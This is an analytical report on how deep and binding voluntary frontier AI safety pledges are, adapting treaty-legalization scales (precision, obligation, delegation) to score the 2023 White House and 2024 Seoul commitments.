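# Measuring the depth of voluntary frontier AI commitments

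## What makes a voluntary AI pledge deep or shallow?

A voluntary frontier AI commitment is a public promise by a company that builds highly capable ("frontier") AI models about how it will test those models, protect them or report on them. A government usually asks for the promise and announces it, but no law requires a company to sign. The two best-known sets are the commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024. How much such a promise requires is a separate question from whether the company keeps it, and is harder to answer.

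A company can keep a promise in full without changing anything. At Seoul, the signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will assess and handle severe risks from its most capable models. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said they would do so "where they have not done so already". OpenAI had met this promise before it signed. In the same announcement, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, referred to the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. OpenAI may still have had to revise that framework to meet other Seoul provisions on what a framework should contain.

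The same provision required more of other companies. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published a framework by March 2025. Of the twenty companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments by then, eight are not on the list, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. To meet the provision, a company with no framework had to write one and make the decisions that go into it. How much a pledge demands therefore depends on both its wording and who signs it.

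### Compliance and depth

Compliance is whether behaviour matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason, so judging it means comparing a company's conduct with the text. This definition follows one that the political scientist Oran Young gave in 1979, which *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) uses as the starting point for its review of the research. Depth is how far a commitment requires an actor to depart from what it would have done without the commitment. It is judged by comparing the text with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the company would have done had it never signed.

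Compliance with a pledge doesn't show how deep the pledge is. Suppose a company would have spent 2% of its computing power on safety tests anyway. If it promises 2% and spends 2%, it has kept a pledge with no depth. If it promises 10% and spends 8%, it has broken its pledge but spent four times as much computing power on safety tests as it otherwise would have.

The depth of a pledge is how much change it calls for. Researchers use a separate term, effectiveness, for whether the underlying problem gets solved. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an example of full compliance without effectiveness. The members of the International Whaling Convention kept to the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A deep pledge can also be ineffective if it makes companies pay for a safeguard that does not work.

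### The two sets of commitments

The Biden administration sought the White House commitments as a stopgap while it worked on an executive order and legislation. Seven companies agreed to them on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more followed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

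The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promise to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments are to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others available in July 2023.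 The companies intend the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. The September group signed a slightly different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI.

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained the Seoul commitments for the AI summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies had signed by the opening day, May 21, 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. On February 7, 2025, the British government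 brought its list to twenty by adding four companies, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

The Seoul text covers a narrower subject than the White House text, but in more depth. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: managing risk, being accountable for it, and being open with outsiders about it. The companies commit to setting thresholds, which are levels of risk they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explaining what they will do if a model reaches one. In extreme cases, they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all. They had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework.

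A paragraph before the numbered ones commits the signatories to "current best practices" and then repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word. It added almost nothing for the nine companies that had already made those commitments.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

In the 1990s, political scientists argued about depth and compliance in treaties. Several scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that penalties matter little and that future agreements could do without them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the observation but rejected the conclusion.

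Their objection starts from the fact that states choose which treaties to make. A government that expects to break a promise has good reason not to make it, or to bargain for an easier one, so many of the hard promises are missing from the treaties that researchers study. Because of this selection problem, researchers cannot tell from a high compliance rate alone whether states would keep any promise they made or make only promises that are easy to keep.

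Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has missed that orchestras with less time to rehearse choose easier pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler. Counting mistakes is informative only if she also knows how difficult the music was, and a treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of the music.

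A small model of a trade agreement links depth to punishment. Two states each charge tariffs of 100% on the other's goods, and a treaty would cut both tariffs by the same proportion. Both would gain from the treaty, but each could gain more for a while by raising its own tariff again while the other kept to the deal. As the agreed cut gets bigger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat that the other side will return to high tariffs for some number of periods deters cheating. In the model, a 5% cut needs a threat of two such periods, and even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in situations of this type, deeper promises need stronger enforcement. If nobody is prepared to enforce, states that mean to keep their word will settle for shallow treaties and have excellent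 compliance records.

The historical evidence mostly favours the argument. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, when the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those under construction. SALT II allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. Where agreements became more demanding, as in world trade, states also strengthened the penalties. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War count against the argument, since one of them cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues are unsure how to interpret these treaties, because the baseline for them is the behaviour of a Soviet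 political system that was about to collapse.

By contrast, a costly rule for oil tankers did achieve high compliance. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and nearly every owner installed them, even though they were expensive and reduced cargo space. A ship without the right certificate could be barred from port or detained, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

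So high compliance does not prove that a promise was shallow, and it is weak evidence of anything until we know how deep the promise was. This part of the argument carries over most safely to AI companies. They also choose what to sign, and neither the White House text of July 2023 nor the Seoul text sets a penalty for breach. One difference is that a company may sign mainly for its reputation or to delay regulation, and so might accept a demanding promise that it does not expect to keep. Companies would then be less likely to avoid hard promises, and we would expect more broken ones.

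The best-known compliance scores for AI pledges come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues graded companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%. The scores don't distinguish companies that changed their behaviour from companies that were already doing what they pledged, and there is reason to think some were. Slaughter and May, a law firm, pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the signatories would be red-teaming their models before release anyway and that several already published some information about them.

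### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes set out the rival position three years before Downs and colleagues attacked it. Downs and colleagues call it the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together rather than an offence to punish.

On this view, states generally tend to comply. Officials have little time to reassess whether each obligation is still worth following, so they follow the rule unless something important has changed. Negotiators have usually spent years fitting the treaty to their governments' interests. States also feel bound by law, much as people do. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that no statistics could confirm this assumption, but defend it as the more useful one for anyone trying to improve compliance.

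In their account, states rarely violate treaties deliberately, and most apparent breaches have more ordinary causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous, and two governments can read it differently in good faith. Some states lack the means to do what they promised. A government that undertakes to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Some changes also take years, so a state may seem to be in breach while it is still working toward compliance. The remedies are therefore clearer rules, technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and more openness about each party's actions.

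A company may break an AI pledge without acting in bad faith. Two companies could honestly disagree about what counts as "robust" red-teaming, and a small developer may have nobody who can test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. For breaches like these, clearer wording or a shared testing service would probably do more good than a fine.

The managerial account does not solve the selection problem, however, because it explains why parties break their promises, not which promises they choose to make. Chayes and Chayes themselves write that parties negotiate with their own future compliance in mind, and that where compliance looks doubtful the result may be "a looser, more general engagement". Clarity and assistance can help parties comply with a text, but they do not make an easy text more demanding.

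The better defence of loose agreements is that they may start a process in which the parties come to take the problem more seriously. Downs and colleagues grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more to deepen cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They object only that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand. The White House text of July 2023 described its commitments as "only a first step", which reflects the same hope. The hope is reasonable, but it makes measuring depth more important, because someone has to be able to tell whether later pledges require more than earlier ones.

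### Five measures

A pledge as a whole is too mixed to measure in one go, since a demanding promise may sit next to an empty one. The unit is therefore the provision, the smallest part of a pledge that requires one distinct action. Five measures apply to each provision:

- Precision: how clearly the provision defines the conduct it requires or forbids.
- Obligation: how firmly it binds the signatory, from an explicit denial of binding force up to an unconditional legal duty.
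- Delegation: how much authority third parties have to interpret the provision, apply it or settle disputes about it.
- Effective cost: the part of the cost of doing what it requires that the company would not have borne without the pledge.
- Verifiability: whether someone outside the company can establish, from evidence they can obtain, that the company kept it.

Precision, obligation and delegation describe a pledge's text, and political scientists together call them legalization. A careful reader can score them with little more than the document. Scoring effective cost and verifiability requires facts about the company, such as what it was doing before it signed, what it had planned, and what it lets outsiders see.

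Only effective cost measures depth in the strict sense, because only it compares a commitment with the baseline. The first SALT agreement would score well on precision, obligation and verifiability, because it limited objects that can be counted, was legally binding, and covered missile silos that each side could watch with its own satellites. Yet its effective cost on land-based launchers was low, because it required almost nothing beyond what the two governments were doing anyway.

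The other four measures matter because a costly demand can still have no effect. If a provision is vague, nobody can tell what conduct it requires or what that conduct would cost, and the signatory can choose the cheapest plausible reading. If it binds weakly and no third party has authority over it, a company can drop it when it becomes expensive. Verifiability determines whether anyone would notice a breach. The tanker rules changed behaviour partly because an inspector in port can check for a ballast tank, whereas oil discharges in mid-ocean usually have no witnesses.

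## How are precision, obligation and delegation scored?

Precision, obligation and delegation come from a theory about treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses them to describe how law-like an international agreement is. An agreement can have each characteristic to a greater or lesser degree. The paper proposed them in place of the view, held by many political scientists, that law is something a sovereign enforces by coercion. Those political scientists had paid little attention to international law because almost no international rule meets that standard.

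In their theory, obligation means legal obligation, so that others can judge the parties' behaviour under international law and often under domestic law. Delegation can include authority to make further rules as well as to apply existing ones. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three characteristics because it binds everyone in the country, its requirements are unambiguous, and courts and agencies interpret and enforce it.

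An agreement or law can score high on one characteristic and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding, and it gave third parties little authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals, is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is binding but vague. Its ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is workable because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers.

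Agreements can also change over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was just as binding as the Montreal Protocol that followed it two years later, but it consisted mostly of general exhortations. With the protocol, governments made their ozone rules much more precise but changed obligation and delegation little.

### The ladders of indicators

Abbott and colleagues list indicators for each characteristic, from strongest to weakest. The strongest indicator of obligation is an unconditional duty in a text that the parties clearly meant to be legally binding. Their example is the rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The next is a treaty that is binding in form but that states expect each other to abandon if circumstances change. Duties with reservations, conditions or escape clauses rank lower. Most arms control agreements,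 for example, let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Hortatory language, which urges an action without quite requiring it, is weaker still, as when members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Recommendations from bodies that have no power to make law rank near the bottom, and an explicit denial of any intent to be bound ranks last.

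The precision list has five levels. The most precise rules leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Next come rules that leave substantial but limited questions, then rules that give the parties broad discretion, then standards that have meaning only when applied to a specific situation. The lowest level is for texts so general that nobody can tell whether conduct complies. A rule such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" settles in advance what is forbidden, whereas a standard such as "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards. Domestic law can rely on vague standards because it has courts to apply them. Treaties seldom do, so the states that a vague standard is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Similarly, a company that makes a vague pledge with no outside judge gets to interpret the pledge itself.

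Delegation has two lists, each ranked from high to low. The list for settling disputes runs from courts with general jurisdiction through binding arbitration, non-binding arbitration and mediation to pure political bargaining. The list for making and implementing rules runs from binding regulations with central enforcement through monitoring with publicity and confidential monitoring to a mere forum for negotiations.

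Abbott and colleagues did not turn these lists into numerical scales, and they warn that none of the three characteristics can be fully reduced to a measurement procedure. Their table rates agreements only as "high" or "low", so the Helsinki Final Act is listed as high in precision, although their text calls it moderately precise. They also note that John King Gamble had earlier rated treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing what the four points meant. A scale with more points can capture the middle cases, but only if each point has a written description, or anchor, that another reader can apply, and the scores are still judgements.

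### What the scheme leaves out

Abbott and colleagues deliberately defined legalization to exclude how much a rule demands and whether anyone obeys it. They left out how much a rule demands because an explicitly non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, and they wanted to be able to describe the difference between the two. They left out compliance so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it. If a rule had to be obeyed to count as highly legalized, the answer would be yes by definition.

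A binding and precise rule can therefore be shallow, like the limit on land-based launchers in the first SALT agreement.

A more precise rule can be less strict, though precision and strictness are easy to confuse. Abbott and colleagues give an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Suppose drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour, and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour slower than normal. A "drive slowly" sign will bring them down to 40. A speed limit of 55 is far more precise but will not slow them at all.

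If an AI company usually spends 200 hours testing a new model, a promise to spend at least 100 hours is precise but requires no change. A promise to test "much more thoroughly than before" is vague, but the company would have to do more testing if it took the promise seriously.

The example works only if drivers read "slowly" in good faith. Abbott and colleagues add that where no third party has authority to interpret a rule, general wording usually lets people interpret it in their own interest. So precision deserves its own score, although a high score doesn't show that a provision is demanding.

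### When the signatory is a company

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses the three characteristics to propose an international body for AI policy, because the scheme covers institutions as well as rules. Treaty law provides the legal background for international governance, but companies can't sign treaties, so the obligation scale needs a different legal basis for company commitments.

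The basic principle of treaty law is that states must perform their agreements in good faith, even when their preferences change. A state that breaks a binding agreement owes reparation to the states it has injured, which may retaliate within limits if they do not receive it. Significant agreements between states are presumed to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so the parties to the Helsinki Final Act specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty would be.

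A company's public pledge, by contrast, is presumed not to be legally binding. In American law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, although courts sometimes protect a person who reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it. Publicly announcing a safety policy usually creates no contract. The policy becomes a legal duty only if the company puts it into a contract, for instance with a government customer, or if a legislature or court imposes it.

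Some general law still applies to pledges that are not contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Investors can sue over false statements that mattered to the value of their shares, though they generally must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

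These laws protect people from being misled, which is different from holding a company to its word. A regulator would have to show that a promise about protecting model weights, for example, was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A vague promise is harder to prove false than a precise one. A company can also usually announce that it is ending a policy, after which nobody can claim that the policy misleads them about the company's future conduct.

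The scales give no credit for general law of this kind, because it applies to almost everything a company says in public and would raise every provision's score equally. Abbott and colleagues treat treaties similarly. A treaty takes the weakest position on each of their dimensions when it has none of that characteristic beyond what the background legal system supplies.

### The 0 to 4 scales

The scales below adapt the ladders to company pledges. The precision scale keeps the original five levels. The obligation scale drops the level for political treaties, which has no clear equivalent for companies, and combines recommendations with explicit denials of obligation. It also makes finer distinctions between promises without legal force, since most voluntary pledges would otherwise get the same score. The delegation scale merges the two original lists.

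| Score | Precision | Obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No conduct would clearly breach the provision. | The company denies that the provision binds it, or the provision only describes, permits or recommends an action. | The company alone interprets the provision and judges whether it has complied. |
| 1 | The provision sets a general standard, such as "appropriate" or "responsible", that has meaning only in a particular case. | The company promises an effort or an aim, with words such as "work toward" or "seek to". | Outsiders have a recognised role in discussing the provision or giving advice on it. |
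| 2 | The provision names a type of action but leaves its scope, method or amount to the company. | The company promises the action itself, subject to a condition or exception that the company judges. | An outside body assesses compliance or writes detailed rules, but the company is free to reject the results. |
| 3 | The provision names a specific action and the cases it covers, but leaves one important term open. | The company promises the action with no such exception, or has a legal duty with one. | An outside body decides, and the company has agreed to accept its decisions, but they lack legal force or cover only some questions. |
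| 4 | The provision names a specific action, the cases it covers and a measurable amount, test or deadline. Only narrow questions remain. | The company has an unconditional legal duty. | A court, regulator or arbitrator can make legally binding decisions on compliance without the company's consent to each case. |

The scores only rank provisions, so a provision that scores 4 for obligation is not twice as binding as one that scores 2. The step from 3 to 4 takes a company from risking its reputation to risking a lawsuit, which is probably a much bigger change than the step from 1 to 2.

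The obligation scale also covers duties that have legal force but little content, such as a contract in which a company agrees only to "seek to" do something. Abbott and colleagues say that such wording creates weak legal obligations at best. It scores 2 in a contract and 1 in a public pledge.

Delegation requires giving outsiders authority, not just involving them. A company that hires specialists to attack its model has delegated nothing if it alone decides what to do with their findings and whether the exercise fulfilled its pledge. An auditor who can inspect everything but cannot give a verdict improves verifiability but adds little or nothing to delegation.

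### Preparing the text

Coders (the people who assign the scores) first split the pledge into provisions. "The company will test its models before release and publish the results" contains two provisions, because the company could run the tests without publishing the results. A list of objects after a single verb, as in "test for biological, chemical and cyber risks", counts as one provision. Other rules would be defensible, but coders need to choose one before they start, because splitting a passage into more provisions gives it more weight in any average.

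Pledges often begin with a general condition, for example that companies will act "in ways suited to their size". Coders copy this condition into every provision it covers, because scoring the provisions without it would make the pledge look firmer than it is.

Coders then mark the verbs and the hedges. The verb mostly determines the obligation score. "Commit to" and "will" introduce a firm promise, while "work toward" promises only an effort. Where a provision contains both, as in "commit to work toward", the weaker verb decides the score, because a company could keep that promise by making some effort and achieving nothing. The precision score depends on the action that the verb introduces. For example, "work toward publishing test results within 30 days" is a weak promise of a precise action. Lowering its precision score because of "work toward" would count the same weakness twice.

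The hedge "as appropriate" can fall under obligation or precision, depending on its meaning. In "the company will, as appropriate, notify the government", it lets the company decide whether to act, so it lowers obligation. In "the company will notify the government by email or letter, as appropriate", it concerns only how to act, so it belongs under precision. If a sentence supports both readings, the coders record the ambiguity and choose the one that commits the company to less, since the company could choose it too. Adjectives such as "robust" and "meaningful" also belong under precision.

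### Scoring and rewriting one provision

An invented provision can illustrate the scales: "The company will work toward appropriate outside scrutiny of its most capable models, where feasible."

The commitment to work toward appropriate outside scrutiny of models scores 1 for precision. Scrutiny could mean a month of testing or an afternoon's conversation with a professor, and "appropriate" doesn't specify which. It avoids a 0 because a company that neither let outsiders examine its models nor tried to would clearly have fallen short. Obligation also scores 1, because "work toward" requires only effort. Delegation scores 0, because outsiders may examine the models but have no say in whether the company has kept its promise.

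Each row of the next table changes the wording to raise one score.

| Wording | Precision | Obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company will work toward appropriate outside scrutiny of its most capable models, where feasible. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Where feasible, the company will work toward giving a laboratory that it does not own 30 days of access, before release, to every model that it trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. | 4 | 1 | 0 |
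| The company will give a laboratory that it does not own 30 days of access, before release, to every model that it trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The same promise, with an addition: "A panel that the government appoints will decide each year whether the company has done this, and the company will accept its decision." | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first rewrite gives the provision a number of days, a deadline and a definition of the models it covers. A smaller change, such as replacing "appropriate outside scrutiny" with "external testing", would have raised precision only to 2, because the company could still choose the tests and the models.

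The second rewrite removes both hedges. Removing "work toward" alone would have raised obligation only to 2, because the company would still decide when access was feasible. However it is worded, a public pledge can rise from 3 to 4 only if the company puts the promise in an enforceable contract or a law requires it.

The third rewrite creates an outside panel to act as judge. Delegation scores 3 because the company agrees to accept the panel's decision, though it could break that promise too. If the panel could only publish an opinion, delegation would score 2.

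If the company put the sentence about access into a contract with a government, obligation would rise to 4 and delegation would normally rise with it, because a court could decide whether the company had broken the contract. States, by contrast, can sign a binding treaty that no court has authority to apply. Abbott and colleagues treat the three characteristics as independent, and the lower levels of these scales mostly are. At the top, the scores for obligation and delegation tend to move together, so analysts should not count a rise in both as two separate improvements.

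This rewriting doesn't show that the provision has become deeper. Every score in the table would stay the same if 30 days were changed to one hour, or if the company turned out to have been giving laboratories 60 days of access for years.

### Measuring agreement between coders

A single person's scores may reflect that person's reading habits. Two people should therefore code every provision independently, using the same written anchors. It helps if they first practise on a different pledge and fix any problems with the anchors. If they change an anchor after the real coding has begun, they have to rescore everything.

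When both coders have finished, someone calculates how well their scores agree before they discuss their differences. Agreement calculated after the discussion would be close to perfect and would not show whether the anchors work. The coders resolve each difference by going back to the anchor and the text, and a third person decides any cases that remain. Some differences will be slips. Others may arise because the coders understood the provision to require different things, which is a reason to doubt a high precision score.

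The simplest measure of agreement is the share of provisions to which both coders gave the same score. Its weakness is that some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder had assigned the same mix of scores at random. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

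Suppose two coders score 50 provisions for obligation. Coder A gives 10 of them a 1, 15 a 2 and 25 a 3. Coder B gives 10 of them a 1, 20 a 2 and 20 a 3. They agree on 40 provisions, so pₒ is 0.80. The probability that both would give a 1 by chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. For a 2 it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, and for a 3 it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. These add up to a pₑ of 0.36. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement, but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

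Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 4 as no worse than one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale better because it takes the size of disagreements into account. One version divides the average distance between the coders' scores by the average distance expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. If nine of the ten disagreements in the example are by one point and the tenth is by two, the average distance is 11/50, or 0.22 points. The distance expected by chance is 0.82, so weighted kappa is about 0.73. Averaging distances assumes that all the steps on the scale are equally large, which is doubtful for obligation, so it is best to report both ordinary and weighted kappa.

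Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all provisions have the same score, which is likely for delegation in voluntary pledges. Suppose two coders each score 40 provisions, giving 38 of them a 0 and two a 1, with no overlap between the provisions they score 1. They agree on 36 provisions, or 90%, but pₑ is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. The coders agree that the text contains almost no delegation, and the low kappa reflects their disagreement about the few exceptions. A report should therefore give the raw percentage and the full distribution of scores alongside kappa.

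A high kappa shows that two people can apply the anchors in the same way, but the anchors could still miss what matters about a pledge. The main academic objection to legalization theory concerns this possibility.

### The constructivist objection

Constructivists in international relations hold that states form their interests partly through dealing with one another, so shared norms can change what a state wants. Finnemore and Toope (2001), whose position is close to this, argued in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* that Abbott and colleagues had mistaken a small part of law for the whole. They suggested "legal bureaucratization" as a more accurate name for what precision, obligation and delegation describe.

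Finnemore and Toope argue partly from counterexamples. States settle sea boundaries largely by appeal to "equity", a very imprecise idea, yet the results are influential and states comply with them. Outside Europe, human rights law affects world politics without any court that states are compelled to obey. Finnemore and Toope ask why precision and delegation should be among law's defining features if law can work without them. They also cite Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink's study of human rights in Latin America. Of the three areas in the study, compliance was lowest for torture, the most legalized area, and highest for democratic government, the least legalized.

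Finnemore and Toope's deeper complaint is that Abbott and colleagues describe what follows from a legal obligation, such as the right to bring claims and seek remedies, but not what makes anyone feel obliged. Finnemore and Toope think much of the answer is legitimacy. People are more likely to feel bound by rules that are public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to follow, and that officials respect. It also helps if the people bound by the rules took part in making them and understand why they are necessary. On this view, law is a continuing practice as well as a set of texts, so someone who reads only the text will miss much of what makes it binding.

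In *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), the original collection's editors replied that it is easier to criticise a concept than to build one, and that their critics had not offered an alternative that was both broader and coherent. They considered their approach already "dynamic" and "process-oriented", and invited Finnemore and Toope to test their claims in a carefully designed research programme.

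This does not answer the point about felt obligation, but the original theory offers a better defence. Abbott and colleagues defined legalization as a set of features that may or may not make rules effective, so the result for torture is a finding about legalization and does not refute the definition. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue similarly in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. They accept that formal definitions can obscure how law works in practice, but find the three characteristics useful for describing the choices negotiators face when drafting an agreement, and do not think using them assumes that harder law is better.

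The objection does limit what the scores can show about AI companies. A safety policy that a company's own researchers wrote and believe in might govern their work closely even if it scored 1 on every scale, while a contract that managers resent might produce only the least effort the lawyers will allow. Interviews with staff or internal records could reveal the difference, but the wording of a pledge can't. A low obligation score therefore means that little in the text holds the company to its pledge, not that the company is likely to ignore it.

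### When softer promises are the better choice

High scores are not always desirable either. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues state in *Introduction*, the opening article of the same collection, that their definition does not present legalization as a superior way to build institutions. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the theory, went further and argued that soft law (any arrangement that is weak in obligation, precision or delegation) is often preferable in its own right.

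In Shaffer and Pollack's summary, Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more credible because breaking a binding agreement has more serious consequences. But states that know they will be held to every word bargain hard and at length, and the resulting text can be difficult to change. Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose softer forms when many parties are involved, the facts are uncertain, the issue is politically charged or the benefits would fall unevenly. States can then use hortatory language and exceptions to limit what they owe and still have an agreement.

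Several of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Nobody knows which tests will matter for models that do not exist yet, and a precise rule could require companies to keep running a test after it has stopped being informative. A threshold in computing operations would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. Here, a broad standard with details that an outside body can update may be better than a precise rule, much as courts have made the vague Sherman Act workable. Such a provision would score low on precision and high on delegation. A provision that scores low on both leaves the updating to the company, which has an interest in the result.

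Precision can also strengthen political opposition. Finnemore and Toope cite a study of trade by Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin, who argued that more precise and binding rules can help opponents of free trade to organise, because they can see more clearly what they stand to lose. Similarly, a company's product teams might resist an exact number of days of testing even if they had not objected to "appropriate" testing.

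Defenders of soft law argue that states will agree to more ambitious cooperation if they do not have to worry about enforcement. In Downs and colleagues' trade model, by contrast, states could sustain deeper tariff cuts only with stronger threats of punishment. Both could be right, because the first claim is about what parties will sign and the second is about what they will keep doing. A company might pledge a fifth of its computing power to safety research only because nobody could sue it for falling short. Analysts therefore can't infer a low effective cost from a low obligation score, and have to estimate the cost separately.

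## How precise and how binding are the White House commitments of 2023?

The White House commitments are mostly firm promises to do loosely described things. The text that seven companies signed in July 2023 contains 24 provisions. Sixteen score 3 for obligation, the highest score a public pledge can get without a contract or law behind it. Only two score 3 for precision, and none scores 4, because the text contains no deadlines or measurable amounts.

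A single coder applied the scales for this report, so a one-point difference between two provisions should not carry much weight.

### The wording of the eight commitments

In the first commitment, companies promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime for every major public release of their models, drawing on independent experts. Each company chooses the experts, the methods and how many hours to spend. The text does not specify who will audit the technology (Fortune, 2023).

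The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, but the commitment doesn't require a company to finish testing before release. The commitment also sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

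The companies also promise "significant attention" to five kinds of risk: weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. This promise is easier to break, because a company could leave out one of the risks. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. It is unclear from the wording whether that testing is enough, and the promise applies only to models within the commitments' scope.

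The heading of the second commitment says only that companies will "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, but the text below it is firmer and commits them to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can" help its members exchange information about threats, so a company could join one and seldom share anything.

The third commitment protects unreleased model weights. Companies will limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights somewhere "appropriately secure", and set up a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak the weights. This programme has to be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those secrets poorly has a weaker obligation. A company can deliberately publish its weights without violating the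 commitment, which is aimed at "unsanctioned" release.

Under the fourth commitment, companies reward outsiders who report flaws, which they can do through prizes, contests or a bug bounty (a standing offer of payment for such reports). Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models would arguably comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment, although they excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, which Transformer treated as a failure to comply.

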